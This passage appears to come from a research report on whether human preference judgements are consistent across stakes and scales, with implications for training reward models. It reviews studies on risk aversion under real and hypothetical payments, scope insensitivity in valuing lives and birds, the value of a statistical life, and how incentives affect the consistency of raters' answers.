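The hypothetical menus raised only the outcome stakes, while the real ones also raised the participants' incentives. People were more cautious with large sums they could win than with large sums that were only described to them. Holt and Laury conclude that people cannot imagine how they would behave when the incentives are high, and tend to underestimate how much risk they would avoid.

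### Did the order of the menus matter?

Everyone who played for large sums had already completed the small menu. In a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the extra caution might therefore come from the order of the menus. They gave 123 people the original menu followed by one with sums ten times as large, and gave 55 others only the high-stakes menu. Both groups played for real money.

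Harrison and colleagues assumed a utility function of the form $x^{1-r}/(1-r)$, where a higher $r$ means more risk aversion, and estimated an average $r$ of 0.37 on the original menu. On the larger menu, the average was 0.57 for people who saw only that menu and 0.74 for people who had completed the original one first. Scale therefore accounted for 0.20 of the apparent 0.37 rise among people who completed both menus, a little over half. They still agreed that larger sums make people more cautious.

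In reply, Holt and Laury ran a new experiment with 216 students, most of whom completed only one menu. They published the results in 2005 under the same main title.

| Experiment | Menus each person completed | Original sums | Larger sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, 10 times | both, real money | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Harrison and colleagues, 10 times | larger only, real money | not asked | 6.0 |
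| Holt and Laury, 20 times | both, real money | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Holt and Laury, 20 times | one only, real money | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Holt and Laury, 20 times | one only, hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 |

When payment was real, the larger scale again produced one more safe choice, even when different people answered the two menus. When payment was hypothetical, scale again made no significant difference. People who had seen the small menu first made 0.4 more safe choices on the large one. This may reflect who was in each group rather than the order of the menus, because the same group had also made 0.4 more safe choices on the original menu, before order could have influenced them.

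The rerun also shows that hypothetical questions distorted answers only at some scales. For the original sums, real and hypothetical payments gave almost identical averages, 5.7 and 5.6, so a researcher who checked hypothetical questions only against small payments would have found no problem.

### From seeking risk to avoiding it

On Holt and Laury's menu, larger sums made people more cautious. In other choices, they can reverse a person's attitude to risk altogether. The economist Harry Markowitz described this in 1952, and Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, summarise the pattern for choices between a sure amount and a small chance of a larger one:

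| Size of the sums | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Small | people take the gamble | people take the sure loss |
| Moderate to large | people take the sure gain | people take the gamble |

Someone might prefer a one-in-ten chance of $10 to a sure $1, but would prefer a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. For losses, the same person might pay $1 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $10, but would rather face a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for certain. Nobandegani and colleagues cite later studies by Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) and Scholten and Read (2014) that also document this pattern.

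An expected-utility function could produce the change for gains only by curving upwards over small sums and downwards over large ones. If a researcher fitted a curve to the small sums alone, it would bend the wrong way for the large ones. Scholten and Read instead combined a flattening utility function with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. Their function for gains is

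$$u(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 + \alpha x)$$

They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.032. With sums in dollars, $10 has 8.8 times the utility of $1, while $10 million has only 1.2 times the utility of $1 million. A person who treats a 10% chance as, say, 15% will therefore gamble for $10 rather than take a sure $1, but will take a sure $1 million rather than gamble for $10 million. One utility function can explain both choices, but only if a second function adjusts the probabilities.

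The reversal does not contradict the caution that Holt and Laury found for sums below $4, because their menu did not offer a choice between a sure amount and a small chance of a larger one with the same average payoff. Choices about millions also have to be hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's results give reason to doubt that people would choose the same way if the money were real.

### When noise looks like a change in preference

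The noise in a random utility model can produce effects that look like a change in the utility function. One example is the common-ratio effect, which is classic evidence against expected utility.

Suppose people choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice divides every probability in the first by four. Under expected utility, this divides the utility of both options by four, so it cannot change which is higher. Yet people favour the $3,000 option in the first choice and the $4,000 option in the second, a pattern called the common-ratio effect.

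Suppose instead that everyone has the same utility function and chooses with the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model. If the utility of the sure $3,000 is 1.2 higher than that of the gamble, 77% choose it. In the second pair, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and 57% choose the $3,000 option. The share falls although nobody's preferences have changed.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking participants for amounts. In the example, a participant would state what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two sums should match. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic difference between the sums in the direction of the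 common-ratio effect. They also gave the participants ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the effect in people whose valuations did not support it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose a person with square-root utility names the sure amount she values as much as an 80% chance of $100. The gamble's expected utility is 8, so the correct answer is $64. If noise raises or lowers that utility by 1 with equal chances, she answers $81 or $49, which average $65. Now suppose all the probabilities are a quarter as large, so she names the amount that makes a 25% chance of receiving it as good as a 20% chance of $100. The correct answer is still $64, but the same noise is four times as large relative to the utilities, and she answers $144 or $16, which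 average $80. The averages differ by $15 although her utility function is the same in both tasks.

If the errors are independent, counting how often the second sum exceeds the first, instead of comparing averages, avoids the distortion in this example. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this method can fail under other kinds of noise, particularly when a person's errors in the two tasks are correlated. They propose a stricter test of choices, in which expected utility fails only if the majority switches from one option to the other. The fall from 77% to 57% would not count as a failure because most people still chose the same option, but a fall from 77% to 40% would.

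By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute part of the difference to earlier researchers' choice of prizes and probabilities, which mostly fell in a narrow range where the effect is likely to appear. A group's majority choice can also switch because its members have different preferences, so this test works best with repeated answers from one person.

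*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up across many combinations of prizes and probabilities, reports patterns that neither expected utility nor its leading rivals can explain. A Caltech summary of the project describes the common-ratio preferences as "small but significant".

### How a noise model can reverse two people

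Noise also makes it harder to use a fitted function to predict choices about larger sums. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary people, Anne and Bob, who choose between a sure sum and an even chance of a higher or lower one. The percentages show how often each person takes the sure sum.

| Sure sum or gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, sums tripled | Bob, sums tripled |
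|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

The choices over small sums fit a model in which Anne has an $r$ of 0.8, Bob has an $r$ of 0.3, and Bob's choices are noisier. Anne has the more risk-averse utility function, and she chooses the safe option more often. But when the sums triple, the same model predicts that Bob will choose the safe option more often than Anne.

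The prediction comes from how the model combines utility and noise. Tripling all the sums multiplies a utility gap by $3^{1-r}$, which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. The noise stays the same, so Bob's preference for the sure sum, though weaker at first, stands out more clearly against it. Neither person has changed, and there is no reason to expect real people to behave this way. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose the riskier of two such options less often.

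Changing the noise curve does not fix the problem. Sung and Wincelberg prove that for the two most common families of utility functions, there is always some pair of gambles that produces a reversal, even if Anne and Bob have completely different noise or the noise varies smoothly between choices. They recommend other families, such as sums of two exponential functions, which can avoid reversals. Their proof covers the logistic noise curve used in reward models, though it concerns gambles.

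### How far can a fitted function reach?

Two utility functions can fit choices over small sums equally well but predict different choices over large ones, so data on small sums alone can't show which function predicts the large choices better. The formula with a constant $r$ predicts no change when every sum is multiplied by the same number. A value of $r$ that gives five safe choices on Holt and Laury's original menu, where all sums are below $4, therefore also gives five at the 20-fold scale. Another common formula, $-e^{-ax}$, gives five safe choices on the original menu when $a$ is 0.2, but predicts nine at the 20-fold scale. People made 6.0 safe choices on average at that scale, which is closer to the first prediction.

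Holt and Laury did find one function that matched average choices at all four real-money scales fairly well, once they allowed for noise:

$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-a x^{1-r}}}{a}, \qquad r = 0.269,\quad a = 0.029$$

This is good evidence that a single function can describe average choices over sums from ten cents to $346.50. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because the fit pools everyone's choices and only 37 people played at the two largest scales. Holt and Laury also fitted the function to all four scales at once, so they did not test whether choices over small sums alone would have predicted choices over large ones.

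Beyond that range, the function soon predicts absurd choices. As the sum grows, its utility approaches a ceiling of $1/a$, about 34.5, and a sure $77 already provides half of that utility. A person with this utility function would therefore take a sure $80 over a coin toss for $10 million or nothing. The function thus has the problem Rabin described, even though it fits the choices used to estimate it.

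Researchers can use small choices to predict large ones when one option is better on every count, such as a sure $3,850 over a sure $2,000, or when the sums are only slightly larger than those tested. For much larger sums, they need choices made at that scale, and hypothetical choices are a poor substitute. At the 90-fold scale, people made an average of 5.3 safe choices when the prizes were hypothetical and 7.2 when they were paid in cash. An experimenter with enough money can check hypothetical choices by paying out the prizes, but nobody can run that check on questions about saving lives or causing serious harm.

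## Do judgements of harm and benefit keep pace with the number affected?

Raters are more likely to compare medical advice or safety warnings than gambles for money, which they are rarely asked about. A mistake in the advice or warnings could harm one reader or thousands. If one utility function underlies raters' judgements, it has to account for the number of people affected. Researchers have found many cases of scope insensitivity, in which people value a benefit or harm almost the same even when the number affected is many times larger. The evidence comes mainly from hypothetical questions about wildlife, refugees and the risk of death.

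### Paying to save birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to value the damage using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. Exxon hired a research team to test the method. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

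For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for covers to keep migrating waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the covers would save each year, and each person saw only one number.

| Birds saved each year | People | Average payment | Median payment |
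|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Payments varied so much from person to person that the study could have missed a modest rise. The 95% interval for the difference in payment between the largest and smallest programmes runs from about −$21 to +$37. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than 50% more to save a hundred times as many birds. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that they would need samples at least twice as large for differences as small as the ones they saw to be statistically significant.

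In its second experiment, the team asked people what they would pay to reduce the damage from oil spills. People offered no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills. The form of the question had a much larger effect. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much.

Economic theory requires only that people pay more to save more birds. Payments need not rise a hundredfold, because household budgets are limited and the first birds saved may matter more than later ones. A panel of social scientists appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration later asked that any survey used to value environmental damage provide evidence that people would pay more to protect more. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to the method's critics, disputes the claim that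 few such tests exist beyond those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and counts more than 30 that used separate samples. The argument continued for decades. In 2024 the economist John Whitehead was still defending his side of a dispute with Desvousges and two co-authors over a stricter test, called the adding-up test (Whitehead 2024). It checks whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a programme sum to what they would pay for the whole.

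Defenders and critics of these surveys can both be partly right, because a survey passes the basic test if payments rise at all with the number affected. For training a reward model, the size of the rise also matters.

### The same rescue in a larger disaster

People may also value the same rescue differently depending on how many others are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this psychophysical numbing. The name refers to an old finding about the senses: the brighter a light is, the more brightness must be added before anyone notices.

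In one of their studies, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. It would supply clean water to 45% of the sick in a camp of 11,000, but only 2% in a camp of 250,000. Students would send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59%. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp. Another 23% believed the opposite, which should have made the large camps more attractive.

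In another study, 165 students imagined running a medical charity and stated the fewest lives a treatment must save in a year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the number rose with the disease's death toll. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

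The same students then ranked three treatments side by side:

| Deaths per year without treatment | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that more than 60% of people ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the share saved. The percentages in their paper add up to about 110%, so the 60% figure may be too high. Numbing was much less common when people could see the numbers of lives saved side by side.

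### Pricing a small risk of death

Many governments compare safety measures with other uses of money by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $392.90 to lower their own risk by 5 in 1,000. Together they pay $392,900 and prevent five deaths on average, which comes to about $78,600 per death prevented, though none of them has put a price on a particular person's life.

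These figures come from IDinsight, a research organisation that surveyed 1,820 people in poor households in Kenya and Ghana in 2019. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, wanted to know how the people those charities serve would weigh saving lives against raising incomes. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and said how much they would pay, in instalments if they wished, for a medicine or vaccine that reduced the risk.

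Payments for small reductions in risk should be almost proportional to the reduction. Suppose someone has money $y$, a chance $p$ of dying, and a utility of zero if she dies. The most she will pay, $w$, for a reduction of $\Delta$ in her risk leaves her expected utility unchanged:

$$(1-p)\,u(y) = (1-p+\Delta)\,u(y-w)$$

When $\Delta$ and $w$ are small, this gives

$$w \approx \Delta \times \frac{u(y)}{(1-p)\,u'(y)}$$

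where $u'(y)$ is the marginal utility of money. The fraction is her value of a statistical life. It does not depend on $\Delta$, so doubling the reduction should nearly double the payment. Limited concern for large numbers of people is no excuse for a smaller rise here, because only one life is at risk.

Everyone in the survey put a price on two risk reductions, in random order. The averages below are in dollars adjusted for local prices and cover the 1,126 people who showed they understood small risks well enough.

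| Reduction in risk | Average, everyone | Average, people asked about this reduction first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | $392.90 | $452.30 |
| 10 in 1,000 | $754.30 | $668.00 |
| Ratio | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Across all answers, payments almost doubled for the larger reduction. But people who have just priced one reduction can work out the other from it, so their first answers are the better test. In those answers, the larger reduction was worth only 1.48 times as much as the smaller one. Given the standard errors, this ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the evidence that payments less than doubled is borderline.

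The amounts people said they would pay fell much further short of proportionality in IDinsight's earlier, smaller pilots. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) states that making a hypothetical vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. If someone would pay $200 for a 1 in 1,000 reduction in the risk of death and $400 for a 30 in 1,000 reduction, the first answer implies $200,000 per life and the second about $13,000. The estimated value of a life then depends largely on which risk reduction the researcher asks about.

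Many people did not understand the probabilities. Only 34% could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk of death, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have picked the option with the larger numbers.

### Risks to oneself and lives in the village

The same people also chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers raised the number of cash payments to see when people would give up the extra life. Redfern and colleagues fitted a logit model, which uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model, and estimated that people valued saving one child the same as 91 payments, or about $91,000.

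They describe this as similar to their estimates from small risks. But they had adjusted those estimates for local prices, and the $91,000 is in ordinary dollars. GiveWell put both on the same footing, and also converted them into the number of people whose consumption would have to double for a year to be worth as much as preventing one death:

| Method | Value of preventing the death of a child under 5 | In doublings of consumption, under 5 | In doublings of consumption, 5 and over |
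|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for small risks | $40,763 | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between lives and cash | $91,049 | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's own weights, August 2019 | not stated | 47 | 85 |

For young children, the two methods differ by a factor of 2.2. Chance could easily explain this, because the standard error on the 91 payments was 44. For the same reason, a close match would have been weak evidence of consistency. The two questions also differ in more than scale, because a parent's payment for her own child is limited by what she can afford, whereas in the village choices she was spending someone else's money.

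The extreme answers are harder to reconcile. In the village choices, 38% of people never gave up the extra child's life, even for 10,000 payments worth $10 million in total. Taken literally, this answer values a life at more than $10 million, while the average payment for small risks implied less than $100,000. Refusals were more than twice as common in Ghana (52%) as in Kenya (24%). They also greatly affect any average, because if 38% of people value a life at $10 million or more, the average is at least $3.8 million, whatever values the others give. A median would depend much less on the figure assigned to people who refused.

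In another set of choices, between saving people of different ages, the fitted value of a person over 40 was −0.71, with a child under five counted as 1, as if saving the older person did harm. GiveWell considered this a possible sign that the method was unreliable. Insensitivity to numbers could produce a negative value even if nobody wished older people harm, because the model assumes that a programme's value is proportional to the number of people it saves. Suppose people always save the children, whether the choice is 100 children against 500 older adults or 500 children against 100. If each child counts as 1 and each adult as −1, the children's programme leads by 600 in both cases, so the model can predict the same choice whatever the numbers.

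GiveWell did not adopt either set of answers outright, but it provisionally gave more weight to preventing deaths and valued deaths at different ages more equally, partly for reasons unrelated to the survey. The change had little effect on which charities it recommended that year. In a later document, GiveWell doubted that the survey had captured a credible set of preferences. By April 2025, it valued preventing the death of a child under five as much as 116 doublings of consumption, according to its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, which describes a grant of about $299,000 to look for better methods.

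IDinsight then tried several of them in Kenya and India. It gave people time to think, warned them that hypothetical answers can differ from real choices, and had them explain the question back to the interviewer. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the people interviewed in Kenya still refused any amount of cash in exchange for a child's life, almost the same share as in 2019.

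### Refusing any price

A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of money. Some people in the 2019 survey explained their refusals by saying that life was sacred and could not be compared with cash.

*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses an experiment by Olivier Chanel in which participants imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half refused. If a person places a statistical value of $7 million on her life, a one-in-a-billion risk of death costs her less than one cent. Extreme risk aversion could explain a refusal at those odds. But some people would refuse however many pills there were. Expected utility cannot represent that preference, because the offer becomes a gift of $220,000 as the chance of death approaches zero. The refusal violates continuity,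 one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

Blasco and Chichilnisky propose adding a term to the utility function that gives catastrophes some weight however unlikely they are. Taken literally, this term implies that people would also refuse to cross a road to collect $220,000. People who refuse to take a possibly lethal pill for money may instead doubt the odds, or object to being paid to risk their lives.

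The question format also seems to produce refusals. When IDinsight offered a choice between cash for other households and access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant, nearly everyone refused any amount of cash. Many of them were probably rejecting the comparison itself, because if refusals showed how much people valued each outcome, family planning would rank above a child's life. These results are preliminary.

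### Is it a value or a mistake?

People may really care less about each additional life. A single utility function can represent this by rising more slowly as the number of lives grows, as the square root did for money. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived size of a war's death toll grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. On that curve, reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 counts about 18 times as much as reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000.

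Such a curve is coherent only if people apply it to a fixed total. In the refugee study, the group at risk depended on what the researchers called a camp. If an administrator divided the camp of 250,000 into 23 smaller ones, the plane would serve a large share of one of them and seem a better use of money, even though it would save the same people. Gamblers who consider each bet apart from their wealth have a similar problem. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls the pattern incoherent because people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but not when it is one of many.

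Researchers can test whether the diminishing concern is a real value by restating the same facts. In the war study, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, or almost exactly proportional, when people saw the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. Someone who truly cared less about each additional death would have no reason to judge the same totals differently. However, when Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students directly which of two rescues was better, 44% chose the one in the smaller camp, even though nearly all of them had just confirmed that both saved the same number. For some of them, helping a larger share of a group may be a considered value.

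*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes findings in which compassion decreases as the number of victims grows. Diminishing concern for each additional victim also cannot explain this decrease. For a utility function to fit these findings, each extra person saved would have to make the outcome worse, and hardly anybody would defend that.

If people fail to grasp the numbers, better explanations should make their answers more proportional. The small-risk questions would test this best, because diminishing concern for larger groups cannot affect them. An experiment could teach a random half of the participants about probability and compare only the two groups' first answers. Filtering out people who misunderstand, as Redfern and colleagues did, gives weaker evidence, since those who pass may differ in other ways.

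Experience may matter too. An article published by the British Academy argues that people judge a death toll against the tolls they usually hear about, most of which are small. If so, people in countries used to mass deaths should be better at telling large disasters apart, whereas a fixed limit on perception would affect people everywhere about equally.

To identify protected values, researchers could change what the money buys. Somebody who refuses $10 million in cash for one child's life might accept if the same money would vaccinate a thousand other children. She would then be willing to trade some lives for others, and a utility function could describe her choices. If she still refused, or refused only when the interviewer mentioned money, researchers could not learn what she values by asking more questions about price.

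None of these experiments asked people to judge a language model's answers. Researchers could easily adapt the bird survey by asking separate groups of raters to score the same dosing error in a leaflet that reaches 100, 10,000 or a million patients. Another group could score all three versions together, to test whether any insensitivity to the number of patients remains when raters can compare them directly.

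## Do people answer more consistently when something depends on the answer?

The people who priced waterfowl or allocated hypothetical kidneys gained nothing from thinking hard about their answers, so a sceptic can blame much of their inconsistency on carelessness. Somebody who would study a pension for a week may tick the first plausible box on a survey. If carelessness is the explanation, the contradictions are weak evidence about people's values, and a developer could remove them by paying raters for good answers. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler wrote that his colleagues dismissed laboratory findings by arguing that "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and added that this was an empirical question.

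### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested the claim with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford very large bonuses. Every student first answered two questions without a bonus. They then answered two questions of another type, one of which, chosen at random, earned a bonus if answered correctly. For 636 students the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a standard laboratory payment. For the other 600 it was a hundred times larger, more than the median student's monthly income.

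The researchers used four tasks on which people make well-known errors:

- In a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10, but the right answer is 5.
- In a base-rate question, 1% of women aged 40 have breast cancer. A scan detects 80% of cancers but also flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive scan has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, and most people guess far higher.
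- In a card task, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Students had to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that every even number has green on its back. The right choice is 8 and brown, but people often pick 8 and green.
- In an estimation task, students generated an arbitrary number (an anchor) from their phone number and year of birth, and then estimated something unrelated, such as how many minutes light takes to reach Jupiter from the Sun.

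Students saw the base-rate and card tasks in an abstract version and in a more familiar one, such as checking who in a bar is old enough to drink.

| Task | Correct, no bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus | Largest gain from the large bonus within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 34% | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
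| Base rates, as counts of people | 25% | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

The large bonus made students work harder. They took 39% longer than students offered the small one, or about 72 seconds more per question, while the small bonus hardly changed their times. But only the puzzles showed a statistically significant improvement from the small bonus to the large one. On the estimates, an anchor 60 points higher raised the average answer by about 29 points with the small bonus and 30 with the large one. The results for the two familiar versions are less clear, because gains as large as the one on the puzzles can't be ruled out.

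A wrong answer to the bat puzzle is easy to catch, because if the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and together they cost 120. People can notice this with an extra minute, but the extra time doesn't help them combine a base rate with a test result if they don't know how. Across all tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues infer that people mostly lacked "the right way of looking at the problem" rather than the will to try. The 68 economists and students they asked for forecasts had expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

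These results concern accuracy, and a student who always ignores the base rate is wrong but perfectly consistent. They are still relevant to consistency because some contradictions come from equally regular errors. For example, gamblers predictably overprice long shots, and Grether and Plott found that they still did so when the payments were real.

### Cycles, repeats and noise

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which researchers varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay improved performance on tasks where trying harder was enough to do better, such as recalling items from a list, but sometimes made it worse. In one experiment, participants predicted which students had won honours and could use a formula that was right 70% of the time.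 Those who earned money for correct predictions relied on the formula less and did worse.

Several of the studies measured consistency directly. In a 1992 experiment by Loomes and Taylor, 21.6% of choices among three gambles formed cycles without payment and 18.5% with it. In Grether and Cox's experiment, 16% of choices were intransitive without payment and 11% with it. Camerer found in 1989 that real gambles did not significantly change test–retest consistency, but a 1953 study reported fewer intransitive choices with real money.

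Camerer and Hogarth count the 1989 and 1990s results as showing no effect, but both rates of intransitivity were slightly lower with payment. They acknowledge that single studies may have been too small to detect a modest change. A few careless participants could also produce differences of this size. Even if the differences are real, most of the cycles remained when participants were paid.

The more common effect of payment was to reduce the spread of answers, mainly by removing extreme ones. In one experiment, higher incentives halved the standard deviation of people's valuations without changing the average. The same effect in pairwise comparisons would change a reward model's scores. Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.10. If a bonus halves the noise, they choose A 90% of the time and the fitted gap doubles to 2.20, although A is no better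 than before.

A larger and more recent experiment found no such reduction. In *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four common tests of risk attitudes to 821 clients of a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students. A randomly chosen part of each group received only a flat fee (€12, or €3 for students). The rest received the fee plus their winnings from one randomly chosen test. Economists use these tests partly to compare people, so the spread of answers matters as much as the average.

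Average choices did not differ significantly in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, students and professional investors were slightly more cautious with real payoffs, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the 12 tests were independent, chance would produce two or more such differences about 12% of the time. But the effect is probably genuine, because both differences appeared on the menu of choices devised by Holt and Laury, who had already found that people become more cautious when large sums are real. The sample of professionals was small, so the other tests could have missed moderate differences among them.

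How participants were paid also made no difference to their consistency on Holt and Laury's menu. Overall, 15% switched back and forth between the safer and riskier options, but the share varied by group. It was about 7% among students and professionals, 23% among bank clients and 13% among clients with a degree. Trouble understanding the menu explains this pattern better than a lack of motivation. People spent about as long on each test for a flat fee as for real payoffs, so they may already have been trying as hard as they were going to.

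Hackethal and colleagues used small and moderate sums, and nearly all of these experiments relied on volunteers. Camerer and Hogarth note that people who volunteer for experiments tend to be motivated even without pay. The results are therefore less certain to apply to people who answer questions for a living.

### Saying and doing in moral choices

When a question has no right answer, real consequences can shift people's average choice instead of making their choices more consistent. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth cite, participants dividing money with another person gave away 48% of an imaginary sum, 28% of about $5 and 23% of about $11. Even if someone answered the same way every time within each setting, describing her choices could require one utility function for hypothetical money and another for real money.

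Researchers can rarely make a moral dilemma real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came close in an experiment with 192 students in Belgium. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine gave no shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

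Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would not press the button, while 16% of those in front of the cages did not press it. Besides facing a real choice, the students in the laboratory had to decide while a timer ran and an experimenter was in the room. They reported having been 55% sure, on average, that there would be no shocks. Leaving out the 12 who were completely sure did not change the results.

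All the students had also rated ten standard dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale went with 2.14 times the odds of redirecting the imaginary shock and 1.35 times the odds of redirecting the apparently real one, though the second figure was not statistically significant. These data do not establish Bostyn and colleagues' conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas do not predict real behaviour. The 95% interval around 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, so the link may be equally strong in both cases. The students given the imaginary shock also answered right after rating the dilemmas, while the others waited a week or two, so a wish to seem consistent could have strengthened the link for the imaginary shock.

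Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already made such comparisons in experiments from 2014 and 2015. A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice. Participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead, and their answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did.

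The participants in that experiment faced the choice twice, and about a third switched. Most of those who switched did so to share the pain fairly, so that the same people would not suffer both times, though all who switched were inconsistent by the measures used in retests. Their second choice depended on the first, so only a utility function over the whole sequence of shocks could represent it. Greater care would not have made these people repeat their answers, and might have led more participants to switch.

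A rater comparing two replies to a parent whose child has swallowed bleach is responding to a written scenario, like the students who only read about the mice. It is unclear whether a developer should prefer the answer the rater would give in a real emergency. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to appear virtuous, which would be a reason to prefer the real choice. But a choice made in 20 seconds may reflect pressure more than values, in which case the considered answer is the better guide. Either way, a rater's consistent answers to written scenarios are stronger evidence of what they endorse on paper than of how they would act.

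### Paying raters

Developers usually pay raters by the hour or by the item, so a rater earns the same for a careful judgement as for a careless one. Paying by the item also rewards speed. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater earns $10 an hour by taking three minutes over each one and $30 an hour by taking one minute.

The closest evidence in Camerer and Hogarth's review comes from clerical work, where money can keep people diligent after their interest fades. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies, 41 of which measured how much people produced. Most of those found that higher pay raised output, but only six studies measured quality, and the effects there were weak. In a separate experiment, people copying questionnaires onto forms worked faster and made fewer errors when they could earn a bonus, but larger bonuses worked no better than small ones. VoxEU's *how financial incentives affect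 performance* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues in which financial incentives reduced performance on interesting tasks, possibly because people stop enjoying the work for its own sake. Comparing poems might be interesting at first but clerical by the three-hundredth pair, so the effect of a bonus might change along the way.

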